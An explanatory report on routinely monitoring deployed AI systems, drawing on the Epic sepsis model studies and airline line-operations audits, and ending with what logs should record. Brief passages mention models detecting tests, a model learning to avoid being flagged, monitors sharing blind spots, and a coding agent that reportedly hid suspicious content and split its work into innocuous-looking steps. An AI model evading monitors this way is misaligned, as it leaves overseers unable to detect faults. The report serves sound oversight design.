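# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Routine Operation

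## What routine monitoring is and why incident reports are not enough

Routine monitoring of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means observing it during its ordinary work, on a schedule or by sample, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a hospital might regularly compare the scores from its prediction software with what later happened to the patients, or a company might read two hundred randomly chosen conversations from its customer-service chatbot every month. The purpose is to learn how the system usually behaves and how often it fails, and to notice when either changes.

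Both the developer, which builds the AI model, and the deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work or product, can carry out routine monitoring. One firm can be both, but a hospital or an insurer commonly relies on a model that it did not build and cannot inspect, while the developer sees little of what the model does there. Stein and Dunlop (2024) found in *Safe beyond sale* that the relevant information was scattered among the companies that host models, the companies that build applications on them, the users and the people whom the results affect. They wrote that even developers hold only part of it.

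The usual unit of observation is the session, which is one complete conversation or task with all its inputs, outputs and tool calls. Many sessions now involve an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A session may also contain a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Someone who reads only an agent's final answer can miss most of what the agent did.

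Monitoring has to continue because a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy can change over time, which is called drift. A chatbot that answers tax questions can drift even if nobody modifies it. When tax law changes, people start asking about the new rules, and answers that used to be right become wrong. The chatbot can also drift suddenly when the developer replaces the underlying model.

Organisations sometimes confuse routine monitoring with several similar safety activities. One is pre-release testing, as when a retailer tries out a refund-handling agent on a few hundred invented requests before launch. Such tests are limited because the tester chooses the inputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives further reasons why they fall short: a model can respond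 differently to the same input on two occasions, real users interact with it in ways that no test set covers, and some models have detected that they were being tested.

After launch, the retailer may use live blocking, which is software that reads each session as it runs and stops any refund above a set amount. It acts on single cases, and its log records only what it stopped, so someone has to check the other sessions to find the bad refunds it let through. Incident-driven monitoring begins only after a harm, failure or complaint, such as when a customer complains and the retailer traces what happened.

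Finally, an audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard at a particular time, and the auditor often comes from outside. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship as an open question. Rao and colleagues also use "monitoring" to mean any measurement after deployment, including incident tracking, so their term is much broader than "routine monitoring" is here.

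### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are useful because they capture severe and unusual events that a modest sample of ordinary sessions would probably miss, and a good investigation can establish a cause. Stein and Dunlop point to transport safety boards, whose accident investigations sharply reduced deaths in high-income countries. But an organisation goes wrong when it treats its incident reports as a description of how the system performs.

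A little arithmetic shows why it is not one. Let *N* be the number of sessions in a year and *p* the prevalence of some problem, meaning the share of sessions in which it occurs. Let *d* be the chance that somebody notices the problem when it occurs, and *r* the chance that a person who notices it files a report. The expected number of reports is then

*R* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*.

The incident file contains only *R*, the number of reports, so systems with very different failure rates can look the same. If 1% of a million sessions go wrong, people notice a tenth of the failures, and one in twenty of those people reports it, the deployer receives 50 reports. If 0.1% of a million sessions go wrong, people notice half the failures, and one in ten of those people reports it, the deployer also receives 50 reports, although the first system fails ten times as often. Trends are also hard to interpret,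 because reports can double when use doubles or when the deployer adds a prominent "report a problem" button, even if the system hasn't changed.

Many deployers know *N*, at least roughly. Public databases generally lack this figure, because their entries come from outside and don't include a count of ordinary use to divide by. Everyone finds *d* and *r* harder to estimate. A fluent wrong answer gives the reader no sign of the error, so *d* can be tiny for the failures that matter most. On *r*, participants in NIST's workshops described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and pop-up surveys that most users ignore and unhappy users answer. One participant said that current efforts seem to aim at incidents, which "themselves are so dependent on news coverage". Stein and Dunlop noted in June 2024 that AI incidents were recorded only through voluntary programmes, which were less comprehensive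 than the mandatory ones in other industries.

Serious incidents are also rare, which makes trends hard to detect. If a deployer had one serious incident last year and three this year, the difference could easily be chance, and waiting for more data means waiting until more people are harmed.

Some harms never form an incident. Suppose a screening tool ranks job applicants with certain surnames slightly lower than their qualifications merit. Each rejected applicant gets an ordinary rejection that could have many explanations, and so has nothing to report. The pattern appears only in the aggregate. Rao and colleagues cite a question from earlier work on incident databases about how a reporting system can capture harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level." It probably cannot unless somebody also counts the cases in which nothing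 seemed to happen.

Airlines ran into much the same limits with accident reports, and responded in part by putting trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights, in a programme called the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA).

### The Epic sepsis model

A large failure can go unnoticed, as one well-documented case shows. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, but the early signs are vague. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems ran software from Epic Systems. Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model, which calculated a patient's risk every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high.

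Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, retrospectively checked the model against records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 27,697 adult patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used their own definition of sepsis rather than the vendor's account of who had it. Their definition combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

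At an alert threshold of 6, Wong and colleagues counted 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert and 1,709 cases of sepsis without one. The remaining cells in the table of alerts against sepsis cases can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that a detector flags. The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that a detector leaves alone, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Even at that specificity, most alerts were false, because hospitalisations without sepsis outnumbered those with it fourteen to one. Only 12% of alerted hospitalisations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Clinicians had also spotted most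 of the flagged cases themselves. The model flagged just 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases, which is the study's best measure of what the tool added to ordinary care.

The study also measured discrimination using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which does not depend on where a hospital sets the threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis above a randomly chosen one without. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

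Much of that gap came from how Epic defined sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, the physician whose group ran the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse the company of a faulty calculation. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

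No incident had exposed any of this, because a single missed case of sepsis shows almost nothing about the tool and a single false alarm is only a nuisance. When the model misses a case, the patient deteriorates without an alert, but clinicians also miss sepsis without software. Some hospitals had even reported success with the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

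The public incident record came after the study and drew on it. The OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021), an entry in its incident monitor, has the same date as the study's publication and cites the study as its evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 123* dates the incident to 1 August 2021, about six weeks after publication and 21 months after the last admission in the data. Individual hospitals may well have had internal complaints that never became public. But finding the failure rate required counting every admission, including the uneventful ones.

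The Michigan study was a single retrospective validation, not a continuing programme, but it used the same method as routine monitoring. It used data the hospital was already generating, included every eligible case whether or not anyone had complained, and checked each one against a standard independent of the vendor. A hospital with the same records could run the same comparison every quarter.

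The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which looked for reasons why the model's performance differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside validations. The figure of 0.63 therefore describes Michigan in 2018 and 2019, and another hospital could not have relied on it any more safely than on Epic's own figure. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raises the possibility that some of the health data feeding the model encoded clinicians' own suspicion that a patient had sepsis.

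All this concerns the first version of the model, which Epic has since replaced. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a successor in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own historical patient data.

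Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version of Epic's model through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system switched to it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

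The alerts still burden staff. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerted encounters involved sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have performed quite differently. The 2026 study therefore advises each health system to validate the model locally.

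It also acknowledges a problem that any monitoring of a working system will face. Alerts can prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those same orders, so an alert may have helped cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis, making the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

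Hospitals have been slower to change than the vendor. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Michigan used the original for its alerts until around November 2024, when it adopted the new version, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings on the problem.

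### How far the practice has come

Unlike the sepsis model, a general-purpose chatbot or agent doesn't have a single output or a fairly clear right answer within days, and methods for monitoring such systems are much less mature. The broadest account of the field is the March 2026 report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees, including model hosts, deployers, third-party evaluators and academics. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and excerpts from the papers were sorted into the same themes.

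The result was six categories of monitoring. The table gives the question that defines each, with one difficulty that Rao and colleagues report.

| Category | Defining question | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting drift when correct answers arrive late or never |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
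| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Knowing what users intended |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Keeping up with changing rules in different places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harms too diffuse for an incident log |

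The categories overlap, as the report acknowledges, but they help identify what a programme leaves out. Operational monitoring of the Epic model could have shown no problems, since a server can reliably deliver a score every 15 minutes even if the scores are poor. The cases the model missed fall under functionality, while staff fatigue from false alarms falls under human factors.

The report describes "best practices, validated methodologies, and common terminology" for monitoring as "nascent". Participants complained that they had no trusted standards to monitor against. They often did not know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. They also worried about cost, privacy and finding qualified staff.

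This is evidence only about what practitioners find hard. The researchers worked from notes of the discussions rather than recordings, and their literature search stopped in June 2025. They did not test whether any method works or estimate how many organisations monitor their systems. Still, nothing published since has obviously filled the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most risk management standards include monitoring and review among the activities that run through every stage, but it leaves the subject out of its own survey to keep the scope manageable.

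The NIST report by Rao and colleagues records several questions about the timing of monitoring without answering them. One is "How to think of monitoring in a temporal, longitudinal perspective, rather than incident-driven?" Participants also asked how often to monitor, whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous, and whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to particular events.

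## How airlines observe normal flights, and what differs when the operator is an AI system

In the 1990s, airlines began using the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) to study normal flights. An observer sits in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and records the difficulties the crew meets, the mistakes it makes and how it handles both. The observer does not grade the pilots or record their names.

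### How LOSA arose

LOSA came about because managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know, in 1994, whether pilots used anything from a new training course when flying passengers. The course taught crew resource management, which covers how pilots communicate, divide work and check each other's actions. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, a 2003 paper by the method's developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues, reports that Delta's only evidence came from simulator sessions and line checks, in which an examiner rides along and grades the crew. Many managers thought these showed whether pilots were proficient but not how crews normally worked together.

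Delta turned to the Human Factors Research Project at the University of Texas for help observing its flights. The developers worried most that pilots would fly differently in front of an observer, so a letter told the pilots that these were not check rides and that all the data would go straight to the university. Within three months, a mixed team of airline and university observers had made more than 450 observations. TWA, US Airways and American Airlines ran similar audits over the next two years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dates the Delta partnership to 1994, but *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, dates the start of the work to 1991.

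The first audits rated teamwork. Later in the decade, the Texas researchers added threats and errors. A threat is something the crew did not cause but has to deal with, such as a thunderstorm or a fuel-loading mistake by ground staff. An error is the crew's departure from what it or the airline intended, and it can lead to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying at the wrong altitude. For each error, the observer records whether the crew caught it, made it worse or did not respond. The airline therefore also learns what its crews do well, which accident investigators seldom see.

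Continental Airlines ran the first audit of this kind in 1996. It used the results to set targets, made changes throughout the organisation and developed a course for all pilots on managing errors. It repeated the audit in 2000. Captain Don Gunther, Continental's manager of human factors training, reported better use of checklists and a 70% fall in "non-conforming approaches", meaning descents to the runway that did not meet the criteria for a stable approach.

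That figure comes from the airline's own before-and-after comparison, which had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the audit from whatever else changed at Continental over the four years. Gunther was also partly reporting on his own department's work, and pilots who had taken the course knew what the observers would be looking for.

ICAO's manual has somewhat better evidence from an unnamed airline that pioneered LOSA in the same years. Observers found that 34.2% of approaches missed the criteria in 1996 and 13.1% did in 1998, even though the 1998 criteria were stricter. The airline's flight recorders, which also run when no observer is aboard, showed a similar decline, so it is unlikely that crews were merely flying better for the observer. These results still do not establish that the audit caused the improvement.

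Observers at the same airline recorded errors on 74% of flight segments, with an average of two per segment, and 85% of the errors had no consequences. An airline that relied on incident reports would have learned of almost none of these errors.

ICAO endorsed the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) in 1999 as the primary tool for developing countermeasures to human error in aviation, and made it the centre of its human factors programme for 2000 to 2004. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a guidance circular for airlines, made LOSA a voluntary programme that needs no regulator's approval, and the FAA still lists the circular as active. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that helps airlines carry out the audits, has collected more than 20,000 observations at more than 70 airlines since 1996, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

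### The ten operating characteristics

Klinect and colleagues define LOSA by ten characteristics and hold that an audit without all of them is not a LOSA.

1. Observers ride only on regular scheduled flights. Training flights and line checks are off limits because crews expect someone to assess them there.
2. Observers leave names, flight numbers and dates off the form, and analysts report results only for a fleet or the whole airline. Pilots who fear that a record will reach management may be tempted to "fake good performance".
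3. The crew may refuse. The observer then takes another flight and asks no questions. Many refusals are a sign of distrust, and the airline should suspend the project.
4. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that the airline will not use the data for discipline, and every pilot gets a copy. The LOSA Collaborative will not work with an airline that lacks one.
5. Observers fill in a form built on a framework, usually threats and errors, that covers the conditions of the flight as well as the crew's actions. Without a framework, the airline would struggle to make sense of so many accounts.
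6. The observers are people whom the pilots trust, and most are line pilots from the same airline. Management and the pilots' association each draw up a list of candidates and invite those who appear on both.
7. A jointly appointed representative or a neutral outside body holds the data, so that individual observations stay confidential.
8. Before anyone analyses the data, three to five representatives from different parts of the airline check the raw records with the analyst. If an observer has logged an error for a missing callout that no procedure requires, they correct the entry. Managers then find it harder to dismiss unwelcome results as bad data.
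9. The patterns in the data become targets, such as fewer unstable approaches. A follow-up audit after two to three years measures whether the airline's changes worked.
10. Management and the pilots' association report the results and the planned changes to the pilots without long delay. Pilots who hear nothing will conclude that nothing came of the exercise, and may resist the next one.

Klinect and colleagues assign five of LOSA's ten operating characteristics (numbers 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10) to winning the pilots' trust, and warn that without it a LOSA is only "an elaborate line check". They knew of no pilot disciplined for anything observed on more than 2,200 LOSA flights. Because these five characteristics deal with how people feel about an observer, they need the most rethinking when the operator is an AI system.

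An observer may spend three or four hours writing up one flight, so the LOSA Collaborative tries to limit each observer to 15 flights. Training takes five days: two in the classroom, two on first observations, and one to compare results and settle differences. The FAA allows two to three days for training but recommends calling observers back after one or two flights to correct misunderstandings. It also advises no more than two observations a day and one to three months for the whole set. A 300-flight audit that includes international routes needs 20 to 25 observers.

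The FAA's rule is at least 50 observations per fleet, which is enough to find common problems but gives only a rough estimate of how often they occur. If observers see 8 unstable approaches in 50 flights, or 16%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 29%. A drop from 16% to 12% between two audits of 300 flights each could well be chance, but in its worked example the FAA treats the same drop as proof that the airline's changes succeeded.

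### What an observer in the cockpit can miss

Most writing on LOSA comes from the people who developed it. Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *State of the Art LOSA*, a review for the French civil aviation authority, found few critical documents, so they also interviewed experts. They object mainly that the observer sees the crew only from outside. LOSA distinguishes intentional non-compliance, in which a pilot knowingly breaks a rule, from procedural error, in which the pilot means to follow the rule but makes a mistake. The difference is the pilot's intention, which the observer does not ask about. LOSA's designers left out a debriefing after the flight so that crews would not feel graded. Joseph and Moulin think a careful debriefing would be worth that risk.

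Joseph and Moulin also doubt some of the counts. LOSA's developers reported that errors with automation and checklists were the most frequent, but these are the easiest for an observer to notice, so the data show only that they are the most often observed. In another set of results, only 2% of errors occurred during taxiing and parking. Crews may make few errors then, but an observer who is tired by the end of the flight may also miss some. The method counts a small error that the crew leaves alone as a failure to respond, although experienced pilots sometimes ignore a harmless error to save their attention for something more important.

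Pilots may behave differently under observation despite the safeguards. *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality* (Lee and Lee, 2023) cites earlier work that lists the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by being watched, among the influences on LOSA data. The FAA's circular calls this "angel" performance.

### Flight data monitoring

Airlines also study normal flights without an observer, through flight data monitoring, which US airlines call flight operational quality assurance. The aircraft's instruments record each flight, and software looks for readings outside set limits, such as excessive speed on approach. The airline learns how often and where its aircraft exceed those limits. ICAO's manual points out that the data do not show what the crew was doing or saying beforehand.

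The FAA describes flight data as the aeroplane's perspective, voluntary incident reports as the pilot's, and LOSA as that of a neutral third party. Flight data and pilots' reports both depend on something going outside the normal range, while a LOSA observer also records flights on which the crew handled everything well. However, a LOSA takes 6 to 12 months from planning to final report, and flight data arrive every day.

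Airlines learn more by using LOSA and flight data together. In one of the FAA's examples, an airline finds many unstable approaches during a LOSA, sets new limits for an acceptable approach, and then uses flight data to check whether crews keep to them until the next audit. Joseph and Moulin's complaint about observer bias is also easier to answer when there are recordings of the same events.

A company that runs an AI agent can copy this arrangement. Software can count failed tool calls, refusals and unusually long sessions across all traffic, while people read a smaller number of sessions in full. The counts might show that a refund tool failed 400 times last week, but somebody would probably have to read what the agent wrote to discover that it had been misreading the refund policy.

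### Which rules carry over to an AI system

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people look at results over many cases and then retrain the system or redesign the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. LOSA most resembles the systemic layer, since its observers speak up only if they see serious and immediate danger. Reviewers of AI sessions likewise need a way to raise the alarm if they find ongoing harm.

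Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that research on automation in aviation and nuclear power has dealt with similar questions for decades, but they argue that the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI systems call for new forms of oversight. Aviation's rules are therefore a starting point, and anyone adapting a rule needs to check whether the reason for it also applies to AI systems.

The principle of judging the whole system before blaming the operator has good support in both aviation and AI safety. The FAA's circular explains that if 5% of crews miss a callout, the problem may lie with those crews, but if 50% miss it, the procedure is probably at fault. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, including her lesson that "operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs".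 Dobbe is writing about the people who operate AI systems. Applying the lesson to an AI system as the operator is an inference, but a modest one. When an agent issues a wrong refund, the cause may be the model, but it may equally be the company's instructions, an out-of-date policy document or a badly designed tool.

Several of the ten characteristics apply to AI systems with little change because they do not depend on the operator being human. Reviewers still need to look at ordinary work, use a form based on a framework, check their records against the written procedures and use the results to set targets. The FAA also suggests that airlines report design problems to the aircraft manufacturer and write their own procedures to work around them in the meantime. This is also good advice for a deployer that cannot change the model it uses.

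The table covers seven points on which human and AI operators differ. Its aviation rules come from the LOSA documents. The implications for AI systems, both in the table and in the discussion below, are inferences from those rules except where a source on AI is named.

| Aviation rule | With an AI operator | Basis for the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Crews may refuse an observer | Lapses for the system, carries over to people | Inference |
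| Findings never lead to discipline | Changes into a limit on using findings in training | Inference, with Dobbe on blaming human operators |
| Observers record no identities | Reversed for the system, carries over to people | Inference |
| Observers sample many crews | Changes to sampling many kinds of task | Inference |
| Observers take brief notes | Lapses where full logs exist | Inference |
| The audit repeats after two to three years | The interval lapses, the cycle carries over | Gaube and colleagues on drift and release cycles; the timing is inference |
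| Most observers are peers | Changes, because similarity becomes a weakness | Inference |

#### Consent, discipline and identity

Pilots can refuse an observer because a forced observation would frighten them and spoil the data. An AI system has no career to protect, so this reason does not apply, and a deployer that let its agent opt out might lose the sessions it most needed to read. The consent of the users and employees who appear in those sessions is a separate question. The FAA (2011) kept the right to refuse when it extended LOSA to maintenance technicians and ramp workers, which suggests that the right extends to anyone under observation, not only pilots.

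An airline that sees many crews decline observation knows it has a problem with trust. The deployer of an AI model gets no such warning, because the model doesn't decline. The nearest equivalent may be employees who quietly move their work to a tool that nobody monitors.

The promise not to discipline anyone also loses its first purpose, because a model does not fear dismissal. A model may still behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested or watched, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and reassurance from management will not prevent this.

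LOSA findings are used in a general training course for all pilots, whereas an AI developer can train a model directly on the sessions that reviewers flagged. This replaces the risk of discipline with the risk that the model may learn to avoid being flagged without correcting the fault. A developer should therefore keep some sessions and some checks out of training, so that it still has an independent measure of whether the model has improved.

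The original promise should still apply to employees. Dobbe cites research showing that frontline operators of AI systems are blamed for wider failures they have little or no control over. If a clerk approves a bad refund that an AI agent proposed, and gets a warning after the session is reviewed, other clerks will learn to keep their mistakes out of the log and the deployer will know less than before.

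A LOSA observer must not record who was flying, but a reviewer of AI sessions needs to know the model version, the deployer's instructions, the tools the model could use, its settings and the time of the session. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a particular update introduced a fault or reproduce the fault under the same conditions.

According to ICAO's manual, the forms used in a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) include the aircraft type, the cities flown between and the pilots' years of experience, because the airline needs these to compare parts of its operation. A model version is much more like an aircraft type than a pilot's name, so recording it is similar to what LOSA already does. But LOSA leaves out dates, which can identify a crew, while AI monitoring can hardly work without them. A precise time can also help to identify a user, so the deployer has to keep details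 about the system while protecting details about the user.

#### Copies, logs and updates

Flight crews differ, and some may be tired or badly led, so the FAA tells airlines to sample as many crews as they can. Ten thousand sessions with the same model version are more like ten thousand flights by one crew. The outputs vary somewhat from one run to the next, but most of the variation comes from what users ask and what the system has to work with, so reviewers should spread their sample over tasks, languages, tools and types of user.

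Shared faults make rare problems more serious. Suppose an unusual phrase causes a model to misread the refund policy, and the phrase appears in one session in 10,000. A service with a million sessions a day would make about 100 such mistakes daily, yet a random sample of 50 sessions would have a 0.5% chance of including one. An airline sample of that size also has limits, but the same hidden fault isn't present on every aircraft at once. Once a fault in the model is found, it is easy to look for elsewhere, and a single correction may remove it from every copy, though a bad correction would spread just as fast.

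A deployer with one model also needs a substitute for the FAA's rule of thumb about 5% and 50% of crews, because it has no other crews to compare. It can compare settings. If the same version fails in the sales department but works well in accounts, the instructions or documents used in sales are the first things to check.

AI monitoring has its clearest advantage in record-keeping. ICAO's manual recommends that LOSA observers carry a pocket notebook, write as little as possible in the cockpit and fill in the detail later, so that they stay unobtrusive. This restraint is unnecessary when software can log every input, output and tool call. Several reviewers can read the same session independently, and the deployer can measure how often they agree. Reviewers can also return to old sessions with new questions.

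LOSA's narratives serve a similar purpose, however, and are worth continuing to write. LOSA's developers told new observers to "write the story of the flight" and assign codes later if necessary. A short account of what an agent was trying to do, what got in its way and how it responded will be more useful in a year than a tick beside "tool error".

A log may supply part of the debriefing that Joseph and Moulin wanted. If an agent deletes a file against instructions, its chain of thought may show whether it misread the instructions or ignored them. The chain of thought is evidence about the agent's reasoning, but a reviewer should not assume that it describes that reasoning accurately.

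Logs also have weaknesses. They don't show what the user did with the answer after closing the window. Replaying a session may produce a different result, because the model's output can vary and the websites it visited may have changed. A LOSA observer doesn't know how the flight will end, but someone reading a log can easily see the ending first. ICAO's manual warns that accident investigators judge decisions with the benefit of hindsight, and reviewers of AI sessions could do the same. One remedy is to have them assess each step before they look at the result.

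LOSA's interval between audits is too long for AI systems. Airlines wait two to three years because they need time to study the results, change procedures and let the changes take effect. Gaube and colleagues identify model drift and shorter cycles from development to deployment as particular challenges for overseeing AI. A deployer that waited three years would be comparing two different systems, perhaps with several others in between. It should still measure, make changes and measure again, but schedule this around system updates as well as at regular intervals. The FAA lends some support to this by suggesting that airlines schedule a LOSA after an operational change, such as the arrival of a new aircraft.

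The FAA also tells airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before observing normal flights, because nervous crews will not behave normally. That reason does not apply to an AI system. The deployer should probably observe the system sooner, since hurried repairs after an incident can introduce new faults, although the human staff may be more careful than usual during that time.

With each update, a deployer can often run the old and new versions over the same period, assigning sessions to each at random or running one silently, as the health systems did with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model. Continental had no such comparison, so a deployer whose new version makes fewer errors has much better reason to credit the update than Continental had to credit its audit.

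#### Peers and similar models

LOSA relies on peers for two reasons. Pilots relax more easily around another line pilot, and someone who knows the airline's procedures can follow what the crew is doing. Only the second reason applies to an AI system. Someone who has handled insurance claims will notice things in an AI claims agent's work that a software engineer would miss. LOSA also limits each observer's workload to prevent fatigue, and a limit is needed for the same reason when people read an AI system's cases.

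However, an automated monitor, a model or classifier that flags sessions for possible human review, may do much of the reading. The monitor may come from the same developer as the system it checks, or be another copy of the same model. In either case, it could share the system's blind spots and fail to flag its mistakes.

Airlines have a milder version of this problem. The FAA recommends drawing 10% to 20% of a LOSA observer team from outside the airline, because the airline's own staff stop noticing hazards they see every day. It also recommends assigning observers to fleets other than their own. Outsiders matter more in AI monitoring. A deployer that uses a model to check a similar model should also have people read some of the sessions the monitor passed as clean, and should consider adding a second monitor from a different developer.

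## What to record, how many cases to read and how often

Reviewers can read only what the organisation has logged, so it has to decide what to log before the system goes live. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the measures before building the system. For example, a company that wants to know whether customers who used its refund agent came back with the same problem needs an identifier that links the two contacts, and it cannot add one to past sessions.

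### What a usable record contains

The record should cover the whole session, because single steps can look harmless. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use, and IT Brief Australia reports that one agent tried to hide suspicious content and worked in small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic.

A deployer also needs a written rule for where a session ends, for instance after 30 minutes without activity, and should use the same rule in every period it compares. Other things being equal, longer sessions are more likely to contain an error. If each step of an agent's work has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a session of 10 steps has a 1.0% chance of containing an error, and a session of 50 steps has a 4.9% chance. If users start giving the agent longer tasks, the share of sessions with an error will rise even though the agent works as well as before.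 Logging the number of steps lets the deployer report errors per step as well as per session.

The table lists the fields that a usable log needs.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Session number and a coded customer number | Finding repeated faults with one customer |
| Time, model version and settings | Tracing a fault to an update |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) | Telling a bad instruction from a bad model |
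| Inputs, including any documents the system retrieved | Telling a missing source from a misread one |
| Tools available, tools called, and their results | Finding loops, failed calls and unauthorised actions |
| Outputs, and the chain of thought where available | Judging the answer and how the system reached it |
| Outcome | Checking the answer against what happened later |
| Reason for selection and chance of selection | Calculating rates correctly from the sample |

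OpenAI's case also shows why the log should include the system prompt. According to IT Brief Australia, the wording of the developer's prompt had encouraged the agent's behaviour. After OpenAI changed the prompt, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Comparing incidents before and after such a change requires knowing which wording each session ran under.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, gives reasons for recording several other fields. An agent's final response can be correct even if the agent took an unsafe action to reach it. When a system looks up documents before answering, a poor answer may come from a failed search or from misreading good documents, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

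Outcomes are the hardest field to fill because they are usually recorded in another system. If the chatbot's log shows that it promised a refund, reviewers have to check the payments database to see whether the customer received it. Naveed and colleagues divide an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the computers that run it, and the business process that uses the results. None of their sources monitored all five layers, and only eight monitored four. Engineers can make these records much easier to combine by passing a shared session number between systems from the start.

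Changes to the system need their own record. *Statement 4* of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) suggests that agencies make decisions and changes traceable from requirements to their effects in operation. The record could be a dated list of every new model, prompt, tool and policy document. A later section covers the privacy law and policy that determine how long an organisation may keep all this material.

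### Sessions that never reach the log

The sampling frame is the list of sessions from which a sample can be drawn. Sessions missing from this list are often unusual, and even a perfect random sample provides no information about them.

IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1% of traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents fell outside monitoring, mainly in custom-built or local set-ups. The figure is OpenAI's own, and few deployers are likely to match it. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops complained that they did not know who was using which systems, since employees with an approved AI tool may still take some questions to a service on a personal account or device. The employer has no log of those sessions, which may well include the ones an employee would rather the employer not see.

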